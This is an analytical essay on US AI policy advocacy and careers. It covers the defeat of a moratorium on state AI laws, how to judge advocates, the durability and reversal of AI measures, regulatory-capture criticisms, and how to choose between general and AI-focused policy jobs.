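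Several of these explanations could be true together, so most evidence that one of these people mattered doesn't count against the others. Bannon and Davis attacked a "semi-truck sized" loophole in the text, the same flaw LawAI had described, so LawAI's argument could have reached Blackburn through them or through the child-safety groups.

### Whether her vote decided it

Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed. Opponents needed four Republicans, assuming that every Democrat voted with them. Nguyen counts Blackburn, Hawley and Paul as the first three, and Susan Collins, who signed on late that evening, as the probable fourth. But Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* also lists Ron Johnson of Wisconsin among the rebels. If Johnson, Hawley, Paul and Collins would all have opposed the compromise even if Blackburn had stayed, the moratorium would have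 failed regardless of her decision, but it might have survived if Collins was following Blackburn.

The bill also had to go back to the House, where Republicans had a very small majority and Marjorie Taylor Greene had threatened to vote against it if the moratorium stayed in.

The lopsided result is weak evidence of how many senators the campaign persuaded. Neil Chilson, whose account the writer Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, says the final vote let everyone save face once the moratorium was going to lose. Even Cruz voted to remove it. The close contest was over the first four Republicans, and it had ended hours earlier.

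### How much credit anyone can claim

The broad opposition very likely helped to defeat the moratorium, and Blackburn's withdrawal was fairly likely necessary for that defeat. LawAI probably helped to spread the legal argument. Nobody outside Blackburn's office can say with confidence whether her decision depended on LawAI, Bannon or the child-safety groups. Shapley values can't settle this, because calculating them would require knowing what each combination of these people and groups would have achieved without the others.

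The counterfactual effect of LawAI's analysis is doubtful even if Blackburn read it. On 30 June the privacy group EPIC (2025) also argued that the exemptions might fail because of the "undue or disproportionate burden" condition. If EPIC's lawyers found the flaw themselves, LawAI's contribution was to publicise it perhaps half a day sooner. That could have been decisive with a vote due that night, but it is a much smaller contribution than finding a flaw nobody else would have seen.

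The public accounts hardly mention staff. Somebody in Blackburn's office presumably compared the compromise with Tennessee's law, and Cantwell's committee aides presumably collected the statements from more than 20 critics. Whoever put the phrase about undue burdens into the compromise may have done more to sink the moratorium than most of its opponents. An aide who told Blackburn on Monday morning that the exemptions didn't work could have had more influence than anyone named in the press, and would have been expected to keep quiet about it. This makes it hard to learn from such cases whether junior policy jobs matter. An evaluator would have to interview the aides, preferably after they had left Congress.

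Others had reason to claim the win. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had led a letter from Republican governors, called it a monumental win for the governors. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation told supporters in *Victory! Dangerous A.I. Moratorium Struck Down* that Congress had heard their calls. Transformer gave a lot of the credit to AI safety groups, naming LawAI, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. These claims can all be true if each means only that the group helped.

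Some of the claims also look less impressive when compared with the number of messages Congress normally gets. Davis said that 3,000 people had made 9,000 contacts with their senators. That averages 90 per senator, or 170 per Republican senator if they all went to Republicans. An extra 170 messages in a day would have been noticeable but not overwhelming.

The losing side's account is no more reliable. Cruz blamed China, the governor of California, a teachers' union leader and left-wing groups, but left out the Republican governors and legislators who had opposed him. A senator who wants to revive a proposal has good reason to play down opposition from his own party.

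People who worry about AI catastrophe also have to ask how much defeating the moratorium reduced that risk. Mowshowitz writes that opponents hardly ever mentioned catastrophic risk in public, although he presumes it mattered behind the scenes. Transformer bets that a moratorium covering only laws against extreme risks would have passed. On that view, the groups succeeded because their interests matched those of stronger allies, who may be absent next time. Still, California enacted SB 53 later that year, and the moratorium would have given it a strong financial reason not to. The effect on AI risk is therefore real but indirect, and it lasts only as long as later attempts to override state laws fail.

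### Judging advocates instead of single wins

On the Monday of the deal, Transformer said the AI safety movement needed to reckon with losing every major policy fight. Less than 24 hours later, the movement had won one. The quality of the groups' work could not have changed much overnight, but anyone judging them by results would have reached opposite conclusions on the two days.

*The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Teles and Schmitt, 2011) compares two American campaigns that had similar strategies and very large resources. The campaign for health care reform ended in a law in 2010, while the one for a cap on carbon emissions produced a bill that never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt say the difference may have been mainly luck. Most campaigns resemble the carbon one, and even well-designed campaigns usually miss their more modest goals.

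They also doubt that evaluators can learn reliable tactics from the winners, because opponents adapt. Flooding Congress with phone calls once showed mass support but became nearly useless when everyone did it. Interim goals can also mislead, because a small law may be a step towards a larger one, or it may let politicians feel they have dealt with the problem.

Teles and Schmitt therefore advise funders to make many different bets and judge the whole portfolio over the longest feasible period, including the time after a law passes, since some reforms later unravel. Their most radical suggestion is to evaluate advocates rather than particular acts of advocacy. A funder would ask whether an organisation adapts when its tactics stop working, whether it attracts good people, and whether others in the field listen to it. They compare the evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who has to judge unreliable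 sources from long experience with them.

A funder can learn more from the results of a portfolio of advocates than from one advocate's record. Suppose a good advocate has a 5 per cent chance of a major win each year, and a poor one has a 1 per cent chance. After ten years, 60 per cent of good advocates and 90 per cent of poor ones will have won nothing. Someone who began with even odds that a particular advocate was good should therefore lower that only to 40 per cent if the advocate wins nothing in that time. A funder with 20 advocates can judge them as a group much more reliably, because 20 good ones would win about ten times in ten years and 20 poor ones about twice. The advantage is smaller if the wins are shared, as with the moratorium, because one lucky win then counts as a success for a dozen grantees.

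An aide has only one career, so this advice is less useful to them than to a funder. It also makes failure hard to detect. Teles and Schmitt point out that a cause can lie dormant for decades before it succeeds, but a hopeless cause would look the same in the meantime. Reputation is an imperfect substitute for results. Teles and Schmitt admit that competitors may judge one another too harshly and friends too generously, and that all advocates have strong incentives to exaggerate their importance. In a field as small as AI safety policy, where many people know one another, a well-liked organisation could keep its funding for years without changing anything.

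The two men discuss the article in *A shield not a sword*, a later interview with Firetail, a consultancy that evaluates advocacy. Teles says they wrote it mainly to help people resist funders who demanded proof in advance that a campaign would work. He compares advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, in which the advocate spins the cylinder every day and mostly hits an empty one. If the odds are taken literally, the average wait for a bullet would be about 55 years. Teles concludes that a group that gets a bill passed may have had a terrible strategy and been lucky, and that people almost always read too much into political success.

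He still thinks organisations should measure whatever helps them improve, but he worries that such figures turn into an audit once donors see them. This only partly answers the objection. An organisation that measures itself in private may learn that it is failing, but its funders and job applicants won't find out unless it tells them.

Outsiders could learn more by studying defeats as carefully as victories. If eight of ten winning campaigns briefed congressional staff, that is evidence for briefing only if losing campaigns did it less often. The moratorium has attracted so many detailed accounts partly because its defeat was a surprise, and hardly anyone writes one about an amendment that failed as expected.

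Evaluators can also look at preparation, which doesn't depend on the result. Teles says that an advocate still needs to be prepared when an opportunity comes. LawAI had already published two commentaries on earlier versions of the moratorium, so it could analyse the compromise the same night. An evaluator could judge the speed and accuracy of that work without knowing whether Blackburn read it.

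## Reversals, backlash and harm in AI policy work

The Senate voted 99–1 against the moratorium in July 2025, which left state AI laws in place. Five months later, President Trump signed an order targeting those laws by other means. A policy win can be reversed after the next election or at opponents' next attempt, so its value depends partly on how long it lasts. Three American cases are now old enough to give some idea of how long such wins last.

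### The 2023 executive order

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Its main provision on catastrophic risk required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He could do this without Congress because it had never made the reporting requirement law.

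The federal duty has not returned, but testing before release has resumed in a voluntary form. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for government tests up to 30 days before release, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). An earlier draft allowed 90 days. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reports that industry members and David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, lobbied against that draft. The final order also gives AI companies a lot of influence over which models it covers.

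People who worked on Biden's order can't claim much credit for this. The White House changed course after Anthropic announced in April that it was holding back a model, Mythos Preview, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Alberto (2026), in *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, calls the model the true catalyst, and also mentions Sacks's departure from his White House job and growing concern about AI in both parties. In Kingdon's terms, Mythos affected the problem stream, while the Biden-era work probably helped in the policy stream, since a testing centre and agreements with companies already existed when officials wanted them.

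The 2023 order's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations has outlasted the order itself. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than that number of operations, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and a Utah bill and the leading bill in Congress use the same figure. Whoever chose it inside the Biden administration may have had more effect on later AI law than colleagues who wrote whole chapters of the order. The threshold was easy to copy, but its reuse doesn't show that it is a good one.

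### One testing centre, three names

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department in late 2023. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping the word "safety". By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

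Testing continued after the first change of name. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and had signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements built on earlier partnerships, which the centre had renegotiated to fit the new administration's directives. Edwards (2026) explains in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that developers often hand over versions with weakened safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do. Some of the expertise also remained. In July Paul Christiano, who made the 2014 estimate of a politician's influence, was the centre's head of AI safety.

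The centre's independence and influence have fared much worse. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. Burns's successor left after a few months, and the centre still had no permanent head in November. Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently become an informal boss to the centre's staff. Some critics fear this will lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it could bring more prominence and money.

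The Commerce Department's temporary block on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models was a serious test of the centre's influence. The centre seems to have tested the technology days earlier, but according to Transformer, its results had little influence on the decision, which came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds much of the field. Nobody in the government or the companies is legally required to listen to the centre. A tester who joined in 2024 could fairly say that the work had outlasted a change of president, but might struggle to name a decision it had changed.

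Britain's equivalent of the American centre has almost six times the funding. In their reports on models from 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic list vulnerabilities that the British body found, but none that the American centre found. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the American centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That would make the centre harder to abolish, but wouldn't oblige anyone to act on its results.

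### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down and undergo outside audits. It would also have let the state sue developers who failed to comply. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes how he used the group's recommendations to expand a narrower bill, SB 53, in July 2025. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

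California's new AI safety law dropped much of SB 1047. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened the law and that safety and liability provisions were traded away. But the lighter version won Anthropic's support, and other states followed. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists New York and Illinois alongside California as states with laws on the most advanced models. In September 2026, Newsom signed two more bills, which create a framework for independent audits and a state register of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Other legislators wrote these bills, so SB 1047's drafters can claim only part of the credit for bringing audits back.

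An evaluator in October 2024 would have scored SB 1047 as a failure. Two years later it looks more like a first draft of laws in three states, although nobody can know whether Newsom would have called in experts without it. Some people have also kept working on the subject. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment guide to implementing SB 53, has 13 authors, one of whom had joined the California Office of Emergency Services by the time the guide came out. That office receives companies' reports of safety incidents.

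SB 53 has also survived federal attempts to override state AI laws so far. The table shows the main attempts, most of them reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

| Date | Attempt | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in the budget bill | Removed by the Senate |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive order creating a task force to challenge state laws, and withholding some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones | In force; the Justice Department has sued over Colorado's law |
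| 20 March 2026 | White House framework for a national standard | Not law |
| 1 July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement that some state laws conflict with federal regulation | Proposed |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, barring new state duties on AI developers in three areas | Under revision |

Those three areas are risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, so the original FRONTIER Act threatened the core of SB 53. The act's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The Democrats take over the House in January, and their election victory may do more to protect SB 53 than anything its supporters have done since it passed.

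A threat can weaken a state law even if neither a court nor Congress overrides it. Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI Act before any court had ruled on the suits against it, and EPIC says the replacement drops many important safety and testing requirements. In Utah, a bill with duties much like SB 53's cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House called it unfixable. Its author, Republican Doug Fiefia, later beat a sitting state senator by more than two to one in a primary, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia told a panel in December that he would bring the bill back.

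### Fellows on a donor's payroll

Other opposition has targeted the people who work on AI policy. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute. The three senators leading on AI for majority leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licences for AI developers, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

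Some critics in the article objected to the fellows' priorities. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian of Brown University thought Congress might give AI only one short burst of attention. Others objected to the fellowship arrangement. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said that fellows shouldn't work on issues where their funder has policy interests. The former congressman David Skaggs wanted full disclosure, and asked what people would think if the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC supplied foreign policy experts through a foundation.

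Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and didn't direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, said the organisation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. Both pointed out that other organisations fund fellows too. Open Philanthropy had written in August 2022 that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, which fits these replies less well, though it also said that it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview.

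The democratic objection applies even if everyone involved has good motives. Voters can remove a senator who takes bad advice, but not the donor who decided which subjects the office would get free expertise on. Several offices told Politico that the senator makes the decisions, which is true but would be equally true if an oil company paid for the energy aide. This defence is also awkward for anyone with a theory of impact, because a fellow can reduce risk only by having some influence, and the objection becomes stronger as that influence grows.

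Defenders can reply that an office without fellows isn't neutral. Zwetsloot said ideally government would have its own permanent experts, partly to keep corporate lobbying from overpowering it. Until Congress pays for them, it will take technical advice from whoever offers it. This is a good argument for fellowships, but a weaker one for relying on a single large donor with strong views. Disclosing who pays each fellow and finding funders with different priorities would answer much of the criticism, though not Stretton's.

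The article doesn't seem to have stopped the programme, which is still placing fellows three years later. The network also hasn't achieved everything its critics feared. Congress hasn't required licences for advanced AI, and Trump's June 2026 order states that it doesn't authorise them.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of its regulator or shapes the rules to keep out competitors. Raji raised a version of this concern in 2023, warning that licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply. The links she worried about were real. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, an Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. Moskovitz said any returns would go to his philanthropy, and Levine argued the rules would burden the biggest companies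 and spare smaller ones.

Sacks has taken the charge much further. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", a remark that Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes with approval. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down together. In a post quoted at length in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks told him to go ahead, since Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. In November Amodei proposed compulsory risk assessments and audits. According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Sacks answered that big labs can absorb such fixed costs, but that these requirements don't work for the many small custom models businesses use.

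The September argument also revived the funding story. Mizell (2026), in *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, and Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, both drew links between Anthropic's backers and groups that warn about AI. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) added that the experts advising any new agency would come from nonprofits with the same donors. It also pointed out that Amodei's September essay didn't mention product liability, under which a company pays more when its products do more harm.

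People's later jobs give this argument some support. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) names two former Biden officials whom Anthropic has hired, including Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the AI Safety Institute. Of the 13 people who wrote the Carnegie guide to SB 53, two have moved to Coefficient Giving and one to Anthropic. Dean Ball, who advised on it, has moved to OpenAI. A fellowship programme might count some of these moves as people staying in the field, while a critic would see a revolving door.

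However, the laws passed so far don't fit the charge very well. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals rather than on start-ups. Amodei has also said that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because they are important customers, according to MEXC's *CEO Anthropic membantah 'klaim tidak akurat' dari czar AI Trump David Sacks*.

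The industry is also divided over regulation. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to Leading the Future, a political committee. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* reports that the committee spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that Anthropic pledged $20 million to a rival committee that favours stricter oversight. The pledge shows that Anthropic wants regulation, but not why. Zvi argues in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that companies using fear as marketing wouldn't discourage their own staff from talking about it. However, they might do so to control the message.

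Exempting small developers weakens the charge of regulatory capture, but it may miss part of the risk, because a small model that anyone can download may also be dangerous. Weak rules can also be a sign of capture, as the lobbying over the June 2026 order suggests. An aide can at least ask who would bear the cost of each clause, and whether the clause would still seem a good idea if a different company had proposed it.

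### Three kinds of accidental harm

80,000 Hours warns that people in AI policy can do harm by tying safety to one political camp, suggesting the risks are under control when they aren't, or suppressing very useful technology. It adds that a harmful government policy is much harder to reverse than a bad think-tank report. This is truer of statutes than of executive orders, as the revocation of Biden's AI order shows.

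Burns's removal is the closest thing to a documented case of the first harm. Transformer reports that people attributed it partly to the administration's antipathy to Anthropic, his former employer. His tie was to a company, but it had become hard to separate from a partisan one because Sacks had accused Anthropic of bringing in "woke" AI rules through Democratic states. It isn't clear that safety advocates caused the hostility, since Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

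State AI legislation follows party lines to some extent. Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, examined 385 state AI bills and found most activity in Democratic-leaning, younger and richer states. But the bills range from deepfakes to consumer protection, and the same divide appears in environmental and privacy law, so AI safety advocates may not have caused it. Fiefia is a Republican, as is one of the three co-chairs of a new AI safety caucus in the House. Some advocates seem worried about losing conservatives, since Public First Action launched a $15 million project in July 2026 to win their support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

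SB 53's whistleblower protections are the best candidate for a policy that created false reassurance. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened the safeguards. An employee who trusted the publicity could report a danger and then find they had no protection, though there seems to be no record of this happening. The voluntary safety pact that AI companies made with Trump in September 2026 carries a similar risk, because the administration hasn't said how it will monitor the pact.

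80,000 Hours gives a parallel from drug policy. Congress passed major opioid laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions, but deaths kept rising through 2022 as illegally made fentanyl became the main cause. A law aimed at the AI dangers of 2026 could become outdated in the same way while voters assume the problem is under control.

There seems to be no documented case of AI safety policy keeping a clearly beneficial system from people. The temporary block on Mythos and Fable cut off users, but it came out of the struggle inside the administration, and nobody has measured what those users lost or what attacks it prevented. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case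 for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that no harm has occurred, because a useful product that nobody built leaves little trace.

Governments can also use safety powers for other purposes. Juan Londoño of the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute called the June 2026 order a step in the right direction, but warned that the government could use its discretion over which models to examine against companies it is fighting, such as Anthropic (CBN's *Trump Signs an Executive Order that Invites Vetting of Top AI Models*). Anyone drafting a power to block dangerous models should consider who might hold it after the next election.

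### Allowing for reversal and harm

The formula for a policy job's direct value therefore needs a fourth factor, durability, which is the share of a measure's effect that remains when it is needed. Suppose a danger arrives four years after the government adopts a measure against it. If an executive order has a 20 per cent chance of being revoked each year, its chance of still being in force by then is 0.8⁴, or 0.41. A statute with a 5 per cent chance of being repealed each year has a 0.81 chance. A measure otherwise worth 0.002 major decisions, like the clause in the worked example, is worth about 0.0008 as an order and 0.0016 as a statute. The rates are invented, and a real executive order is most likely to be revoked when the presidency changes hands.

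Revoking the order needn't destroy its whole effect. If a fifth of that effect survives in staff, methods or later laws, the order's durability rises from 0.41 to 0.41 + (0.59 × 0.2), or 0.53. Conversely, the testing centre still exists but has lost much of its influence, so counting it as fully intact would overstate its durability.

This factor also applies to decisions made later in a career, but there may be less time for those to be reversed before the danger arrives. The risk of reversal is therefore a slight reason to prefer the indirect route, although short timelines favour the direct one.

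An aide who never makes a bad decision in office can still have a negative indirect effect by making other people less effective. Suppose an aide's careless conduct has a 2 per cent chance of causing a scandal that makes 500 colleagues 1 per cent less effective. If each colleague's work is worth 0.0074 major decisions, the combined value in the worked example, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.01 × 500 × 0.0074 = 0.00074, which cancels a tenth of the value of the aide's own work. A 20 per cent chance of a scandal would cancel all of that value. The loss would not appear in the aide's own record, because the bills that failed would be other people's.

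## Choosing an AI policy job and checking the choice later

Someone with two job offers and a week to decide can't precisely estimate durability, replaceability and the risk of a scandal, so they need simpler rules. 80,000 Hours offers five in its guide to American AI policy: build career capital, work back from the most important issues, find levers of influence, prepare for policy windows, and consider personal fit. It supports them mainly with examples and calls its lists of the best places to work guesses. The studies of staff, fellowships and past decisions are relevant to most of these rules, though they weren't designed to test them.

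### Testing the five rules

The guide advises newcomers to judge a job's career capital by whom they would meet, what they would learn about policymaking, which skills they would get feedback on, and how strong a credential the job would be. By these measures, an internship answering phones in Congress can be better than a job with "AI" in the title. The comparison of fellows with finalists partly supports this advice, because a first placement made people much more likely to be working in government years later. But the payroll study of House aides found no detectable return to experience, and a separate study found a clear benefit mainly for committee chairs and new members. The evidence that career capital helps people get posts is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helps them do more once there.

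Time served may not matter much for promotion either. *How to Climb the Hill*, by Thomas and Clein, draws on interviews with 74 congressional staffers, who often attributed a fast promotion to something specific they had done, such as covering a vacancy or taking on an informal portfolio. A correspondent who wants to work on AI could offer to track it if nobody else in the office does. The interviews don't show how many staffers took on extra work like this without being promoted.

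The argument for working back from the most important issues rests mostly on logic. Someone who can't name a decision they care about has no way to tell whether a promotion brings them closer to it. No study has followed people who planned this way and compared them with people who didn't.

The guide suggests looking for levers by asking whether an organization controls money or rules, or can reliably influence those who do. The Bureau of Industry and Security passes this test because it can block a chip sale. A think tank passes only if officials use its work, which can't be confirmed from its website. Prestige isn't proof of influence either. The federal testing centre is prestigious in the field, but its results had little influence when the government blocked two of Anthropic's models.

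Within Congress, other things being equal, the guide recommends the Senate over the House, committees over personal offices, and the majority over the minority. It adds that this qualification is important, because one influential member can matter more than a whole committee. In its 2026 career review, 80,000 Hours also prefers committee jobs, and says a common route is to work for a member who is active on AI and then move to a committee. Thomas and Clein add that committee staff learn more about the subject and also get to know more people, because committees deal with dozens of personal offices. Some committee staff stay even when a personal office offers them a promotion.

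This preference for committee jobs is consistent with the statistics: personal staff explain less of the difference between offices once bills get out of committee, and experienced aides seem to help chairs most. However, nobody has isolated the effect of a single committee aide, so the preference rests largely on knowledge of how Congress works. It is a good reason to choose a committee job over a similar offer, but not to turn down an excellent personal office and wait for a committee vacancy.

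The case for preparing for policy windows rests on past cases. The guide's example is COVID-19, which turned long-time biosecurity specialists into trusted advisers almost overnight. Another is the fight over state AI laws, in which lawyers who had already written about earlier versions of the compromise took it apart in one evening. Both examples involve windows that opened, so they leave out specialists who spent a decade preparing for one that never did. There may be many more of those specialists.

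The guide claims that someone well suited to a role can achieve vastly more in it, and that poor fit often leads to burnout. House aides do differ enormously in how much they add to an office's output. But the data can't show whether newcomers can predict how much they will add, so a cheap trial is more useful than introspection. Even a trial costs money. One former staff assistant said in Thomas and Clein's interview series that he had applied for more than 100 jobs and lived in Washington on savings for a month before he got one.

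### The advice against a junior civil service post

80,000 Hours generally advises against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step into AI policy, because reaching a senior post usually takes a long time. It makes exceptions for people who are already fairly senior or who bring a lot of relevant career capital from outside government.

The reason it gives applies only to the indirect route. Suppose a new civil servant's job is to measure whether AI models can help a novice make a biological weapon. The civil servant can affect risk without ever being promoted, if somebody acts on the results. An assistant in a department's general technology office cannot count on having a direct effect like this, so slow promotion is a much stronger objection to that job. Before accepting a junior agency post, an applicant should find out who receives the work and whether anyone has to respond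 to it.

Applicants to agencies also often wait months for a reply, according to the landscape guide. The guide recommends fellowships partly because they avoid many of the usual hiring hurdles.

### A general job first, or one about AI risk

The main disagreement over first jobs is whether to take a good general policy job or wait for one whose duties already concern catastrophic risk.

80,000 Hours' *Many AI policy careers won't matter* (2026) favours building career capital over specialising. Most entry-level policy jobs don't focus on AI, so a newcomer who insists on one that does may not get a policy job at all. A general aide learns how bills move through the legislature and can switch to whichever part of government becomes important, while a specialist may have joined an institution that loses its director and its independence within a year.

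A general job, on the other hand, may never lead to AI work. Habryka made this complaint about the people who had gone to Washington, and it gets stronger if time is short. *Policy career planning in the age of imminent*, an essay from the summer of 2026, contrasts two pictures of a career. In the first, impact builds up by roughly the same amount each year for three decades, so it makes sense to spend the early years on credentials, and even a six-year doctorate is defensible. In the second, a few unpredictable windows account for most of a career's impact and the next one to four years are critical, so a doctorate that long looks absurd.

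The essay is mainly an argument against long preparation, although it sounds like an argument for specialising. It says that some of the people who mattered most in March 2020 had no special preparation but were well placed and acted quickly. A general job in the right office would also put someone in a good place to act.

In its guide, 80,000 Hours makes an exception for people who expect the most important decisions within three to five years, who it thinks should probably choose paths that focus on AI earlier. This exception may now apply to a large share of its readers. In an interview by Qureshi (2026), 80,000 Hours cofounder Benjamin Todd cites an estimate by Jack Clark of Anthropic of a 60 per cent chance that AI research will be automated by the end of 2028. If Clark is right, the short timelines covered by the exception are more likely than not.

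In Todd's view, the timeline a person should plan for can depend on how much influence they have now. A new graduate has little, so they may do better to prepare for slower scenarios, while a senior official has a lot and may do better to act now. This is sensible if policy can still affect the outcome in the slower scenarios.

Whether a specialised or a general first job is better can depend on when the decisive choice about AI comes. Suppose a job about AI risk gives someone a 10 per cent chance of influencing that choice whenever it comes, while a general job gives them no chance for three years and a 20 per cent chance after that. The general job is then better only if the choice is more likely than not to come after the third year. If the probability of that is 40 per cent, the general job gives them a 0.4 × 0.2, or 8 per cent, chance of influence, slightly less than the specialised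 job's 10 per cent. The percentages are invented, but the example shows how two people who disagree about first jobs may agree about how Congress works and differ only about when AI will become powerful.

The three-year delay is the most disputable number in that example. The essay reports many cases of people who went from knowing very little to being top experts in some niche within 12 months. 80,000 Hours also thinks people more often overestimate than underestimate how long it takes to become useful. *Takeaways on US Policy Careers (Part 1)* is more optimistic still. It says a large portion of the impact-driven people who entered American policy could make compelling cases for huge wins within a few years, but it offers anecdotes and no exact numbers. Such cases can also overlap, since half a dozen groups could each make a compelling case for the same win after the moratorium fell. The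 essay's advice to study people who rose fast is useful only if readers also look for people who tried the same things and didn't rise.

Timelines matter more when the two jobs involve different amounts of relevant work, as they usually do. An aide who divides a 50-hour week equally among nine issues has about five and a half hours for AI. A think-tank researcher may have seven times as much. To have more effect overall, the aide would have to achieve much more per hour. This is possible, because an hour spent on the text of a bill may be worth a week spent on a report.

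Promotion from legislative assistant to legislative director brings more authority but may leave less opportunity to use it on AI. One director in Thomas and Clein's interviews managed 28 issue areas, which would leave less than two hours a week for each. Thomas and Clein also found that legislative assistants stand out by becoming the person other offices call about one subject, so the assistant job may suit an AI specialist better.

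The impact of taking a job depends on what the runner-up would have done in it. An aide who cares about AI risk usually has different goals from the runner-up, but that matters only if the office lets the aide choose how to spend some of their time. A correspondent without that freedom will answer the same letters as anyone else. At a think tank that hires from people worried about AI, the runner-up would write a similar report, so the person hired mainly adds the difference in quality between the two.

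The general route also depends on contacts being usable when the decision comes. The average House aide stays in Congress for about two years. If the same proportion left every year, about 61 per cent of today's contacts would still be there after one year and only 8 per cent after five. This overstates the loss, since senior staff stay longer and many who leave go to agencies, lobbying firms or think tanks and still answer messages. But an aide who builds a network at 23 has to maintain it to use it at 33. Thomas and Clein also found that when staff leave, an office usually loses what they knew about past attempts and about whom to call, so an office that was persuaded about AI in 2027 may have to be persuaded again in 2029.

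These points favour a job that already involves AI risk for someone who sees at least an even chance of a decisive choice within three years, provided such a job is available and officials use the work it produces. Someone without such an offer should take a general policy job instead of waiting, preferably one where they could take on AI work within a year.

### Party, citizenship and clearance

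Some applicants have fewer options than these rules suggest. Jobs in Congress nearly always belong to one party, and even a past donation can rule someone out of jobs with the other. The November 2026 elections make the choice of party unusually awkward. Lau and colleagues report that the Democrats won both chambers, so they will hold the majority in Congress from January 2027, while a Republican president will choose political appointees until January 2029. A new Democratic aide would therefore be in the majority but shut out of political appointments for two years, and a new Republican aide would face the opposite. Applicants with real convictions should follow them, because colleagues will notice if they don't, and the balance of power can change again before a junior aide has much influence.

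Most federal jobs require American citizenship. Permanent residents can take some posts in Congress, and many think tanks hire people who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Advice on choosing between a congressional committee and a member's personal office is irrelevant to someone on a temporary visa.

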